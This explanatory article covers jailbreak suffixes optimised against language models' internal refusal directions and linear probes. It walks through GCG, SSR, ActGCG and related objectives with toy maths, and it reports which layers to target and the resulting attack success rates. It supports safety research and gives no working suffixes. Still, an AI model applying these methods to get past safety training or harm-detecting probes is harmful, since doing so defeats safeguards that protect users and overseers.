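# Jailbreak suffixes optimised against a language model's internal probes and steering directions

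## What are refusal directions, linear probes and suffix searches?

A jailbreak suffix is text that someone appends to a request so that a chat model answers instead of refusing. Developers train chat models to decline requests for dangerous or illegal help, but since 2023 researchers have been able to use computer search to find suffixes that get around this training. These suffixes often look like gibberish. Most of the searches score a candidate suffix by its effect on the model's output, specifically how probable it makes an answer that opens with agreement. Newer searches score it by numbers the model computes internally while producing its answer, using methods from interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks.

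### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

Before a language model processes text, software splits it into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. The model replaces each token with a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Nearly all current chat models are transformers, in which each layer has two parts, attention and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP). Attention moves information between token positions, so the vector at the word "it" can include information about the noun that "it" refers to. The MLP transforms the vector at each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every possible next token. It picks one, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

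Neither part of a layer overwrites the vector that it receives. Attention computes an update and adds it on, then the MLP reads the result and adds an update of its own:

new vector = old vector + attention update + MLP update

The running sum is called the residual stream. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability for AI safety, credits this view of transformers to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). An activation is the model's vector at one layer and one token position. Real activations have thousands of entries, but this example uses two. If a token starts as (1, 1), attention adds (2, 0) and the MLP adds (1, 2), then the activation becomes (4, 3).

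Because the stream is a sum, a researcher can separate it into the parts that were added. Of the 4 in the first entry, 1 came from the token itself, 2 from attention and 1 from the MLP. Addition also means that if someone adds a vector to the stream at one layer, all the later layers receive it too, as Akar (2026) points out in *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation*, a thesis from ETH Zürich. Without that property, it would be much harder to change a model's behaviour by editing its activations.

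### Chat templates and refusal training

A chat template wraps the user's message in marker tokens that show where the user's turn ends and the assistant's turn begins. The markers after the message have little meaning of their own, but through attention, their activations can carry information from all the preceding tokens, and the model computes the first token of its answer at the last marker. Researchers who want to predict whether the model will refuse therefore tend to read activations at these positions. The number of markers differs between models, and the best position to read can differ with it.

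Developers train models to refuse mainly through supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback, according to *Refusal Before Decoding* (Collu, Conte and colleagues, 2026). In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers, including polite refusals of harmful requests. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judge the model's answers, and further training makes the preferred kind more likely. Both methods shape what the model writes without specifying how it should represent a harmful request internally, so researchers have to discover afterwards where refusal shows up in the activations and whether it takes any simple form there.

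### Linear probes

The simplest instrument for looking is a linear probe. A researcher takes a collection of prompts with labels (say 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless), records the activation h that each prompt produces at a chosen layer and position, and fits the formula

p = sigmoid(w·h + b)

The vector w holds one weight for each entry of h, and b is a single number. The dot product w·h multiplies matching entries and adds up the results. The sigmoid function maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, so p can be read as the probability that the prompt has label 1. With w = (1, 0) and b = −2, the activation (4, 3) gives w·h + b = 4 − 2 = 2 and a p of about 0.88. The activation (0, 3) gives 0 − 2 = −2 and a p of about 0.12.

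The name goes back to Alain and Bengio's *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016), which uses probes to measure how well a flat boundary separates the classes at a given layer. Fitting a probe changes only w and b, not the model.

Probes work well for refusal. Collu and colleagues fitted one at every layer of three open models, the largest with 27 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and found that a probe could tell requests that call for refusal from ordinary ones well before the final layer. They used close to 10,000 prompts, half harmful and half benign. They also had another language model rewrite the harmful prompts in the style of the benign ones and vice versa, because a probe could otherwise score highly by detecting differences in style, such as harmful prompts being shorter or blunter.

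Belinkov's review *Probing Classifiers* (2021) calls the inference from a probe's good performance "less obvious" than it looks. Barez and colleagues explain that high accuracy shows the information is present in the activation, but not that the model uses it. A layer may carry information from earlier processing that no later layer reads, or the probe may have detected something that merely accompanies the property of interest. To check whether the probe is doing more than memorising, researchers can shuffle the labels at random, train a second probe on them, and see how much better the original performs. This check doesn't show whether the model uses the information.

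Low accuracy doesn't show that a model lacks the information either, because the probe's labels may not match how the model represents it. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment on a small model that had learned the board game Othello from records of moves. Probes that classified stones as white or black were 62 to 75% accurate. When the researchers relabelled the same stones as "mine" and "yours", accuracy rose to 99%.

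A probe can be useful for detecting a behaviour even if what it reads doesn't cause that behaviour. Barez and colleagues describe a probe that recognised, almost without error, when a model was about to show a hidden behaviour that had been deliberately planted in it. Causation matters more to someone who wants to change behaviour, because pushing p down changes whatever the probe reads, and the later layers may use different information.

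### Directions, steering and ablation

Researchers test whether a model uses a piece of information by altering the activation and observing how the output changes. Most such interventions on refusal assume that the concept corresponds to a direction in the space of activations. This idea is older than chat models. In early word embeddings, the step from "king" to "queen" was roughly the same as the step from "man" to "woman", as if a single vector represented the change of gender. The general claim is called the linear representation hypothesis. Its strong version says that every concept a network uses is a direction, but Lee and colleagues collect several counterexamples. For instance, language models appear to arrange the days of the week in a circle. The weak version says only that some concepts are directions, so whether refusal is one has to be tested in each model.

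The usual way to get a candidate direction is a difference of means. Average the activations on many harmful requests, average them on many harmless ones, and subtract:

r = (mean activation on harmful requests) − (mean activation on harmless requests)

If the two groups have averages (5, 2) and (2, 2), the difference is (3, 0). Its length, 3, is the distance between the averages, and dividing by it gives r = (1, 0), the refusal direction of this toy model. A probe's weight vector w also defines a direction, which researchers sometimes use in the same way. The directions of w and r can differ because w is chosen to separate the labels as well as possible, while r depends only on the two averages.

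Take again the activation h = (4, 3). Its projection on r, the amount of h that lies along r, is h·r = 4. Steering adds a multiple of the direction:

h′ = h + αr

With α = 2 the activation becomes (6, 3), further towards the harmful side. A negative α pushes the other way. Directional ablation removes whatever lies along r, however much that is:

h′ = h − (h·r)r = (4, 3) − 4 × (1, 0) = (0, 3)

Ablation leaves the second entry unchanged, so any information the model keeps there is preserved. For h, steering with α = −4 would have given the same result. But steering the activation (1, 2) by the same −4 produces (−3, 2), while ablation produces (0, 2). The steered first entry is well below zero, perhaps outside the range that occurs in normal use. Ablating h would lower the earlier toy probe's output from 0.88 to 0.12, but whether the model then stops refusing has to be tested by experiment.

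### The experiments of Arditi and colleagues

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) examined 13 open chat models from five families (Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3), ranging from 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they subtracted the mean activation on 128 harmless instructions from the mean on 128 harmful ones, at every layer and every template position after the instruction. They then chose the best of the resulting vectors on separate validation prompts, judging each by whether it stopped refusals when ablated, caused them when added, and otherwise had little effect on the model.

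In the first test, the researchers ablated the chosen direction at all layers and token positions while the model responded to 100 harmful instructions. The models refused nearly all of these without the ablation, but refused less often and produced unsafe answers with it. In the second test, the researchers added the vector, at the single layer it came from, while the model responded to 100 harmless instructions, and the models refused these as well. For example, Gemma 7B listed the health benefits of yoga without the added vector but declined to do so with it, saying that yoga could be dangerous.

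Adding the same vector produces fluent refusals of yoga questions, which makes it much less likely that ablation stops refusal by damaging the model in some general way. As a further check, the group edited the weights so that the model could no longer write anything along the direction, which is mathematically equivalent to ablation, and ran standard tests of ability. Scores on general knowledge, science questions and school mathematics stayed close to the original for most models. Only accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test built around popular falsehoods, fell consistently, and some of its questions on misinformation and stereotypes are close to topics that models refuse anyway.

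How completely the edit disabled refusal depended on the model and its system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation. On the HarmBench benchmark, the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts that the benchmark's own classifier counted as successful, was 79.2% for Qwen 7B. For Llama 2 7B it was 22.6% with the default system prompt and 79.9% without it. For Llama 2 70B it was 4.4% with the prompt and 62.9% without it. So a model may still refuse most requests after the refusal direction is removed, at least when its system prompt includes instructions to refuse. The group concluded that the wording of the system prompt does not fully explain the gap.

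In a smaller experiment, the group took one adversarial suffix that worked on Qwen 1.8B, the smallest of the models, and ran 128 harmful instructions alone, with the suffix, and with random strings of the same length. Activations at the last token aligned strongly with the refusal direction when the instructions were alone or with random strings. With the adversarial suffix, the alignment dropped to about the level of harmless requests as attention shifted from the instruction to the suffix. The idea behind activation-based objectives is that if a working suffix has this effect, one can try to find others by searching for suffixes that have it.

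Arditi and colleagues present their work as proof that a refusal direction exists in the models they tested. They acknowledge that their method for extracting it relies on rules of thumb and that larger or proprietary models may behave differently. Their suffix analysis covers one suffix on one model. They also do not know what the direction means. "Refusal" describes its effect when manipulated, but the model may be representing harm, danger, or something with no ordinary name. This question is still open, because earlier work had isolated a direction for harmfulness and found that adversarial suffixes left it largely unchanged.

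Later work has complicated the title's claim of a single direction. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed separate directions for 11 kinds of non-compliance, from hate speech to questions too incomplete to answer. In Gemma 2 9B the directions were clearly distinct, with cosine similarities typically between 0.4 and 0.6, where 1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle. Steering along any of them still had almost the same effect. Refusals of harmful and harmless requests rose together, and the directions differed mainly in the style of refusal they produced. The effects of ablation were less uniform. Removing the direction for safety refusals largely eliminated those refusals, but the model still declined 30 to 50% of the requests in categories such as missing information or abilities it lacks.

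The results of the 2024 experiments still hold, but, as Barez and colleagues also caution, a direction that steers refusal need not be the only way the model represents it.

### Searching for a suffix

Steering and ablation reach into the model. A suffix has to work from outside, through text alone, and the method against which nearly all later searches measure themselves is Greedy Coordinate Gradient, or GCG, from Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. Its objective is output-based. The researcher fixes an affirmative opening for the answer, of the form "Sure, here is" followed by a restatement of the request, and looks for the suffix that makes this opening most probable:

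loss = −log P(opening | request + suffix)

The probability of the opening is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the text before it. If an opening has three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.5, the product is 0.2 and the loss is about 1.61. If a change to the suffix raises the first probability to 0.9, the product rises to 0.36 and the loss falls to about 1.02.

The search targets only the opening of an answer because targeting a full answer would demand one exact wording where many would do, and would tie the suffix to one request. Zou and colleagues found that once a model has begun by agreeing, it tends to carry on. They also found that if the target is only the first word, "Sure", the search can succeed with a suffix that in effect replaces the request with a harmless one, such as telling a joke. Repeating the request in the target opening makes this harder.

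Searching for a suffix is difficult because text is made of discrete tokens. With images, an attacker can repeatedly shift every pixel by a tiny amount in whichever direction lowers the loss. Each position in a suffix must hold a whole token from the vocabulary, so it can't be adjusted gradually. Trying every suffix is also infeasible. With a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens and a suffix of 20 positions, there are 600,000 ways to change just one token and roughly 10 to the power 89 different suffixes.

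GCG gets around this by using the gradient to pick candidate swaps. The gradient measures how the loss would respond to a very small change at each position, and GCG uses it to estimate the effect of swapping in each token in the vocabulary. These estimates take little compute, but they assume that the loss keeps changing at its current rate all the way to the new token, which it seldom does. Suppose that tokens were single numbers, that the loss were (x − 2)², and that the current token sat at 0, where the loss is 4 and falls at a rate of 4 per unit. For replacement tokens at 1 and 5, the estimated losses are 0 and −16, so the token at 5 ranks first. The true losses are 1 and 9, so swapping in the token at 5 would raise the loss from 4 to 9.

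So GCG uses the gradient only to shortlist promising tokens for each position. It then samples a random batch of single swaps from the shortlists, runs the model on each resulting suffix to get the exact loss, keeps the best one, and repeats from there. In the toy case, the exact test would reject the token at 5 and accept the token at 1. The same loop can optimise a single "universal" suffix for several requests at once by adding up their losses.

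GCG, introduced in 2023, differs little from an earlier method, AutoPrompt. At each step, AutoPrompt chooses one position in advance and considers swaps only there, whereas GCG considers swaps at all positions. This change made a large difference in Zou and colleagues' comparison, where GCG made the open model Vicuna produce an exact target string in 88% of cases and AutoPrompt in 25%. Two other optimisers never succeeded.

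*Revisiting JBShield* (2026) calls GCG a standard benchmark and uses it to test a defence, and *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) reports success against GPT-OSS-20B, an open model with about 20 billion parameters. But GCG's effectiveness varies widely. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) used it to search for a universal suffix for two Qwen2.5 models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters. The models complied, but with unrelated content such as fitness tips or facts about Marvel characters, and their harmfulness scores stayed below 0.05. The same attack on Llama 3.1 8B scored about 0.28. The Qwen result looks like the joke problem on a larger scale, because the search can find a suffix that makes a model open with agreement without making it answer the request.

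### White-box access

GCG requires white-box access, meaning access to the model's weights, activations and gradients, because it computes its gradient by working backwards through every layer. A search that scores activations has to read them, and it also needs the weights if it follows a gradient. A chat interface gives access to neither, so the research uses open models, whose weights anyone can download.

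Steering and ablation require access to the model's internals for as long as the model is writing, because someone has to alter the activations at every step. Akar gives this as the reason for trying to replace a steering vector with a suffix. A suffix requires access only during the search. The finished suffix is ordinary text that anyone can paste into any model's prompt, though it may well have no effect.

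## How does an internal measurement become a search objective?

GCG's search needs a score for each suffix and a gradient that estimates how that score would change if a token changed. The probability of an affirmative opening provides both, as does any smooth formula that turns activations into a single number. Activation-based attacks therefore keep most of GCG's loop (shortlist swaps, test them, keep the best) and change what it minimises.

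An early example comes from Lin, He and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Jailbreak Attacks in LLMs*. They defined an "acceptance direction" in activation space, hypothesised that moving a prompt along it makes a jailbreak more likely to succeed, and proposed a new objective to test this. Three later methods show the main options:

- Subspace Rerouting, or SSR, from Winninger, Addad and Kapusta (2025), in *Using Mechanistic Interpretability to Craft Adversarial Attacks against Large Language Models*
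- Activation-Guided GCG, from Cakar, Guan and Kehe (2026), in *Optimizing Against Safety Representations*
- ActGCG, from Akar's thesis

Akar leaves the discrete search unchanged, and Cakar and colleagues use GCG's framework with a new loss. SSR modifies the search slightly, so that it can swap several tokens at once and return to a pool of earlier candidates when progress stalls. Cakar and colleagues also built a method that keeps an output-based objective but makes the search continuous. The objective and the search are separate choices, so when a new method does better than GCG, either could be the reason.

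Cakar and colleagues give two reasons for scoring activations, both of them hypotheses. First, the refusal direction may be part of the mechanism that produces refusals, whereas an affirmative opening is only a symptom of a successful jailbreak. Second, the direction comes from many different requests, so a suffix optimised against it may generalise better than one fitted to particular target strings. A more certain advantage is that the search can stop at the last layer it reads, while GCG has to run the whole model to get the probability of an output. Winninger and colleagues report that some of their attacks needed to run only a third of the model.

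### The general form

SSR's general objective covers most of the variants. In slightly simplified notation, it is

loss = c₁ d(e₁, E₁) + c₂ d(e₂, E₂) + …

with one term for each layer that the researcher chooses to target. The vector e₁ is the activation at the first of these layers, and E₁ is the set of activations that the researcher wants it to join, such as all those that a probe classifies as harmless. The function d measures how far the activation is from the set, and c₁ is the weight of that layer in the total. For example, suppose that the set contains every activation whose first entry is zero or less. The activation (4, 3) is then at distance 4 from the set, and (−1, 3) is at distance 0 because it already belongs.

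The researcher also has to choose which token positions to measure. In these models, attention passes information only from earlier tokens to later ones, so a suffix can't change the activations of the request that precedes it. Any useful measurement must therefore be taken at the suffix or at the template markers after it. Winninger and colleagues measure activations at the last token of the prompt. Akar uses all the markers between the user's message and the answer, because they are the same for every request and come immediately before the model starts writing.

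### Probe loss

For the first family of objectives, the researcher trains a linear probe and then searches for a suffix that changes its verdict. Let p be the probability that the probe assigns to "harmful". The loss at one layer is

loss = −log(1 − p)

Since 1 − p is the probability of "harmless", the loss falls as p falls. The loss is about 3.0 when p is 0.95, 0.69 when p is 0.5, and 0.02 when p is 0.02.

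The SSR paper gives this formula but describes p as the probability of "harmless". If that were correct, minimising the loss would make requests look more harmful. The error is probably in the description rather than the attack, because the paper reports that the trained probe weights point roughly along the refusal direction. This direction runs from harmless to harmful, so a probe with these weights gives more harmful requests a higher p.

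The loss flattens as the probe becomes confident that a request is harmless, so the search then gains little by pushing the activation further. The slope of the loss with respect to the probe's raw score, w·h + b, is p, the probe's estimated probability that the request is harmful. If two layers are weighted equally and p is 0.02 at the first and 0.95 at the second, a small decrease in the second layer's score reduces the total loss almost 50 times as much as the same decrease in the first's.

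To train their probes, Winninger and colleagues took 60 harmful instructions from AdvBench, a standard collection, and paired each with a minimally edited harmless version. For example, they changed a request about breaking into a database into one about protecting it. On Llama 3.2 1B, the probes' accuracy passed 95% at the third layer and stayed above 95% in every later layer reported. Like Collu and colleagues' rewritten prompts, the minimal edits guard against a probe that only detects style, but 60 pairs can cover only a small part of what models refuse.

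### Projection onto the refusal direction

A second family needs no trained classifier, only the projection h·r of the activation onto the refusal direction. Cakar and colleagues use this number in two ways:

squared projection: loss = (h·r)²

signed projection: loss = h·r

The squared projection is lowest at zero, the value that directional ablation produces. Minimising it means searching for a suffix that pushes the projection towards zero through text, whereas ablation edits the activation directly. The signed projection has no minimum, because a more negative value always scores better, so −10 is better than −5, for example.

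Cakar and colleagues also average the squared projection over all token positions, all layers, or both, to test whether refusal is concentrated in one place or spread through the model. Positions before the suffix add only a constant to these averages, because the suffix can't influence them.

The steering version of SSR lets the researcher choose the target value. If h₀ is the activation without a suffix, the main part of the loss is

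loss = ((1 + a)(h₀·r) − h·r)²

With a = −1, the target is zero and the formula reduces to the squared projection. With a = −2, the target is the original projection with its sign reversed, so a request that started at 4 should end at −4. An appendix to the paper says that a coefficient of 0 removes the refusal component, but by the paper's formula 0 changes nothing and −1 removes it. The printed loss also has a second term meant to keep the rest of the activation stable, but Winninger and colleagues found that it made little difference.

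Their released code differs from this formula. According to Akar, it compares a target value with the cosine similarity between the activation and the direction r, which is the projection divided by the activation's length. A suffix can therefore lower the cosine similarity without reducing the projection. For example, if r = (1, 0), the activations (4, 3) and (4, 8) both have a projection of 4, but their cosine similarities are 0.8 and about 0.45.

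### Matching steered activations

ActGCG belongs to a third family, which uses a whole activation as the target. Akar runs the request without a suffix, adds a multiple of the steering vector v, and records the result. The search then looks for a suffix that brings the unedited model as close as possible to this target:

target: t = h₀ + αv

loss = ‖h − t‖²

The double bars stand for the length of a vector, so the loss adds up the squared differences between all entries of h and t. ActGCG sums this loss over all the markers and four layers. Akar uses a negative α to steer against refusal.

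This objective is closely related to the steering version of SSR. If v lies along r, steering changes h₀ only along r. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared distance is then the squared error in the projection onto r plus the squared change in everything else. ActGCG gives the two parts equal weight. Real activations have thousands of dimensions and r spans only one, so much of the loss may come from differences unrelated to refusal.

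In ActGCG, the target also depends on the request, because it keeps most of the original activation, including whatever that activation encodes about the subject. Under a projection objective, two requests on different subjects can have the same target value.

### A toy comparison

An example with two-entry activations shows how these objectives can rank suffixes differently. Suppose the refusal direction is r = (1, 0) and a request without a suffix has the activation (4, 3). Steering with α = −6 along r gives the target (−2, 3). The probe has w = (1, 0) and b = −1, so its boundary lies where the first entry equals 1. The search is comparing two suffixes, which produce the activations A = (1, 2) and B = (−3, 8).

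| Objective | Loss for A | Loss for B | Better candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared projection | 1² = 1 | (−3)² = 9 | A |
| Activation matching | 3² + (−1)² = 10 | (−1)² + 5² = 26 | A |
| Signed projection | 1 | −3 | B |
| Probe loss | 0.69 (p = 0.5) | 0.02 (p ≈ 0.02) | B |

Squared projection and activation matching both select A, but for different reasons. Squared projection uses only the first entry, and B's −3 is further from zero than A's 1. Under activation matching, B's first entry is closer to the target than A's, missing by 1 rather than 3, but B loses because its second entry has moved from 3 to 8. If B were (−3, 3), its matching loss would drop to 1 and it would beat A, while its squared projection would still be 9.

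Whether A or B would get a real model to answer depends on what the entries represent. If the second entry encodes the subject of the request, B may have got past the probe partly by turning the request into a different one. If it encodes something incidental, such as punctuation, activation matching rejects B over a difference that doesn't matter. A sits exactly on the probe's boundary, where the model might still refuse.

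### What each objective assumes about refusal

Cakar and colleagues treat each of their objectives as a hypothesis about how a model represents refusal. Minimising the squared projection treats zero as the neutral point, which it need not be. In the earlier difference-of-means example, harmful requests averaged (5, 2) and harmless ones (2, 2), so driving the projection to zero would overshoot the harmless average of 2. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) avoids the problem by subtracting the harmless average from each harmful activation before analysing the differences. The same correction would change the squared projection in this example to (h·r − 2)².

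A search that minimises the signed projection scores every further decrease as an improvement. Piras, Pintor and colleagues (2026), in *Latent-space Attacks for Refusal Evasion in Language Models*, edited activations directly instead of searching for suffixes. Pushing activations past a probe's boundary suppressed refusal more effectively than stopping at the boundary. But in one variant, roughly doubling the distance on Llama 2 7B cut the attack success rate from 87% to 28%. Accuracy on a test of science questions also fell, from 58% to 29%, which suggests that the larger push was damaging the model's ability to write sensible answers. Suffixes may have different limits, since they can only produce activations that some text produces, but these results count against assuming that a lower projection always makes a better attack.

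Projection objectives also assume that a single axis captures most of what matters. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) describes refusal as a subspace with several dimensions, of which the usual direction is one dominant axis. Its experiments amplified this direction as a defence in Falcon-Mamba, a model built without attention, whenever a probe detected harm. This more than halved the success rate of persona jailbreaks, but 30% still worked. The axis therefore had a large effect but didn't account for everything, and a suffix search that scores only this axis doesn't measure changes along the others.

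When a search uses a probe loss, its results depend heavily on the probe's training examples. Winninger and colleagues found that many of their suffixes led models to mention bombs but then write Python classes with names like "Explosion". They attribute this to AdvBench, in which 46% of the instructions concern cybersecurity, and report that both their probes and their refusal directions were biased towards Python scripting. If harmful examples tend to involve code, a direction that separates them from harmless ones can pick up features of code as well as harm. A search can then lower the loss by changing the kind of answer the model gives, without getting it to carry out the request.

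Activation matching partly protects against this, because a suffix that changes the subject should also move the activation away from its target. However, any added text changes the activations somewhat, and the loss penalises harmless changes as much as harmful ones. The method also assumes that some sequence of tokens can get close to the steered activation, which is not guaranteed.

For all these objectives, a low loss is only a proxy for a successful jailbreak. In a single 16-second run of SSR on Llama 3.2 1B, Winninger and colleagues generated 160 candidate suffixes for one request and scored 92 of them as successful. The candidate with the lowest loss, 0.076, failed, while many with losses around 0.11 worked. This is one run on a small model, but it gives a reason to check the model's actual answers to several low-loss suffixes instead of trusting the one with the lowest loss.

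### When a probe and a direction define the same boundary

Probe losses and projections can divide activation space in almost the same way. A probe's boundary is the set of activations h where w·h + b = 0. Winninger and colleagues also define an acceptance region using only the refusal direction r, with the boundary h·r = 0. The two boundaries are identical if w points the same way as r and b is zero. They report that their trained probes approximately met both conditions and conclude that the methods are fundamentally similar, but they don't say how close the match was.

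Piras and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by analysing ablation. They treat the difference-in-means direction r as a probe with no bias term, which gives an activation h the score h·r. Directional ablation subtracts this score times r from h, which is the smallest change that moves h to the probe's boundary, where its output is most uncertain (p = 0.5).

The same account gives the distance past the boundary a meaning. If w has length 1 and the score passes through a sigmoid, then an activation at distance m on the harmless side satisfies

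m = log(q / (1 − q))

where q is the probability that the probe assigns to "harmless". A distance of 0 gives q = 0.5, and a distance of about 2.94 gives q = 0.95. Minimising the squared projection therefore takes an activation only to the point of maximum uncertainty for the bias-free probe. A signed projection or a probe loss can take it well beyond.

The exact result depends on the probe having no bias term. The toy comparison used a probe with b = −1. Ablating (4, 3) gives (0, 3), where this probe's score is −1 and p is about 0.27. A direction specifies which way to measure, but a researcher must still choose a threshold. One classifier in *JailbreakLens* (2024), a study of how jailbreaks change internal representations, projects activations onto a single direction and sets the threshold midway between the median projections of safe and harmful prompts.

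Another classifier in *JailbreakLens* assigns each prompt to whichever group's average is closer, safe or harmful. Its boundary is the flat surface halfway between the averages, at right angles to the line joining them, so the classifier is a linear probe whose weights point along the difference of means. With averages of (5, 2) and (2, 2), for example, the boundary lies where the first entry is 3.5. The bias b is zero only if the two averages are equally far from the origin, because only then does the boundary pass through it. The near-zero bias that Winninger and colleagues found is therefore specific to the probes and models they used, and other models may need a threshold well away from zero.

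Trained weights also do not always point along the difference of means. Piras and colleagues compared difference-in-means probes with linear support vector machines, classifiers that choose w and b to separate the examples with a wide margin. They first removed harmful requests that the model answered and harmless ones that it refused, so that the labels matched the model's behaviour. The support vector machines were more accurate on every model compared, with a moderate gap for Llama 3.2 3B and a larger one for DeepSeek-R1-8B. The researchers' own attack also succeeded less often when they used difference-in-means probes instead. The equivalence is therefore a good first approximation only for some models.

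Two objectives that share a boundary can still lead a search to different suffixes. In the toy comparison, the squared projection and the probe loss both depend only on the first entry, but they rank A and B differently. This may help explain why SSR's probe version had a higher success rate than its steering version on three of four models. Winninger and colleagues call this result odd, given the theoretical similarity between the two versions, and suspect a poor choice of loss for the steering version.

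### Scoring attention instead

SSR also has an attention-based objective, which scores how information moves between tokens. Each transformer layer has several attention heads, and each head computes its own weights for how much information to take from each earlier token. Winninger and colleagues found, as Arditi and colleagues had, that certain heads at the last token attended mainly to harmful words in the request when a suffix failed and mainly to the suffix when it worked.

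Winninger and colleagues measure this shift with a "hijack score", the share of a head's attention at the last token that goes to the suffix. If a head gives 50% of its attention to the request, 20% to template markers and 30% to the suffix, its score is 0.3. One version of the objective raises the score in selected heads. A second version reduces the size of what the heads add to the residual stream. Because a head's attention weights always sum to one, a suffix can't make the head stop attending, so the second version shrinks the vectors that the head collects. They found the second version slightly more effective, though it needed more optimisation steps.

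A high hijack score shows that a head takes most of its input from the suffix positions, but not what that input contains. By the middle layers, heads in earlier layers may have copied information about the request into the suffix's activations, so a head that attends only to the suffix could still receive that information. A probe or a projection avoids this ambiguity by measuring the activation after the information has arrived.

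The attention objective also requires the researcher to know which heads matter. Three methods for identifying safety-related heads in Llama 3.2 1B selected different heads. Winninger and colleagues had no good way of choosing between the methods, because switching off a single head was not enough to jailbreak the models they tested. On Qwen 2.5 1.5B, targeting random heads in the last layers worked about as well as targeting the selected ones, so Winninger and colleagues advise discarding the high success rate on that model. On the other three models, the attention objective was much less successful than the probe loss.

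## Does suppressing refusal at one layer suffice?

A search that scores activations must choose which layers to score. If a single layer controlled refusal, a researcher could target that layer alone. Arditi and colleagues added their refusal vector at one layer but ablated it at every layer, so their experiments don't establish whether a single layer controls refusal.

An early one-layer attack failed. In *Exploring the use of Mechanistic Interpretability to Craft Adversarial Attacks*, the pseudonymous Le magicien quantique (2024), whose GitHub account later released SSR, optimised suffixes for Qwen 1.8B against the refusal direction at layer 15. The search lowered the cosine similarity between the activation and the direction from 0.48 to almost exactly zero, and to −0.05 in its best run, but the model still refused. The author drew no firm conclusion from one small model and a few examples,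 and noted that unrelated vectors in high-dimensional spaces are almost always nearly orthogonal. A similarity of zero may therefore mean little. Padding the request with a repeated letter also lowered the similarity, and the model still refused.

So either the search hadn't pushed the activation far enough, or suppressing refusal at one layer wasn't enough. SSR's layer experiment better distinguishes these possibilities because it checked whether a probe's classification at the targeted layer had changed.

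### One, two and three layers

Winninger and colleagues ran this experiment on Llama 3.2 1B, which has 16 layers, using the probe loss and three-token suffixes. They varied which layers the loss included and tracked the probes' classifications across the model's layers.

| Layers targeted | Successful attempts | Probe verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0% | Harmless at layer 5, then harmful again in the following layers |
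| 5 and 14 | 54% | In successes, a probability of "harmless" of about 0.6 in the middle layers, rising near the end; in failures, a return to "harmful" in the middle layers |
| 5, 10 and 14 | 100% | A probability of "harmless" close to 1 from layer 5 onwards |

The result for layer 5 is the most informative because it rules out a weak optimiser as the reason the jailbreak failed. The search got the layer 5 probe to classify the request as harmless every time, but the model refused anyway.

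The reason the third layer helped is less clear. In the failed two-layer attempts, the activations had returned to the harmful side before layer 14, so the search may have failed to reach its second target. Winninger and colleagues found that the search converges fastest on early layers, and they recommend targeting layers 5 and 10 to reach layer 14. Targeting layer 10 may therefore have helped the optimiser reach layer 14, even if refusal doesn't need to be suppressed at layer 10 itself.

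The three conditions also change the number of layers and their depth together. None targets layer 10 or layer 14 alone, so the experiment shows that layer 5 alone is insufficient in this model, but not that every other layer would be too. Winninger and colleagues say they lacked the time to compare enough strategies to draw a conclusion. The 100% success rate probably does not hold generally, because the same method succeeded on 88% of requests in their main test of this model.

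### How the refusal signal could return

Winninger and colleagues argue that the model's representation of harm is still changing at layer 5, so later layers can undo the suffix's effect there. When they computed a separate refusal direction at each layer, the directions from later layers were almost identical in all four of their models, with cosine similarities approaching 1. They also tested each layer's probe on the activations of every other layer, and probes trained on one late layer stayed accurate on other late layers. This stability begins about two-thirds of the way through the models. Layer 10 of 16 is near that point, which would explain why a change made there tends to last until layer 14.

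Some of this similarity between layers arises because the residual stream is a running sum. If late updates are small compared with the total, the difference between average activations on harmful and harmless prompts will barely change direction from one layer to the next. Stable directions therefore show that a signal persists once present, but not where a returning signal comes from after a suffix has removed it.

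One plausible source of the returning harm signal is the request itself, because the suffix leaves the request's activations unchanged and attention in later layers can read them again. Suppose the first entry of an activation measures harm, and a suffix moves the last token's activation from (4, 3) to (−1, 3) at layer 5. If attention in the next few layers then adds (3, 0) from the request, the activation becomes (2, 3), which is back on the harmful side. A suffix that also has to satisfy a probe at layer 10 must counteract this addition. SSR's layer experiment is consistent with this explanation but did not test it.

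Direct edits to activations can fade in a similar way. When Winninger and colleagues steered the same model at four layers, the activations drifted back towards refusal between the edited layers. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) reports the same fading in a multilingual model that the researchers were steering towards refusal instead. Adding a harm direction at layer 10 made refusal tokens about five times as likely when measured at that layer. The effect decayed within about two layers, and by layer 18 refusal was no more likely than without the edit. Editing several layers extended the effect by only one or two layers. The same direction did produce refusals when the researchers kept applying it while the model wrote its answer.

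Layers may also differ in what they represent. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) splits the refusal direction of Gemma 2 9B into components and examines the interpretable features in them. For one component, the main features at layer 9 concerned procedures, such as step-by-step guides and chemical reactions. At layer 31 they concerned apologies and safety warnings. With this component removed at layer 31, 75% of the answers to harmful prompts were still formal refusals and another 15% became softer deflections. A search that targets only a late layer could therefore change how the model words its refusal.

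### One site or the whole model

Activation-Guided GCG compares objectives that cover different amounts of the model. A site here means one layer at one token position. The table gives the hypothesis each objective tests and the objective's success rate on Llama 2 7B in two versions of the work.

| Objective | What it scores | Hypothesis about refusal | 2025 version | 2026 version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
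| Single | One layer, one position | It depends on one site | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Layer | One layer, all positions | It sits at one depth, across the text | 0.71 | 0.81 |
| Token | All layers, one position | It gathers at one position, through many layers | 0.74 | 0.76 |
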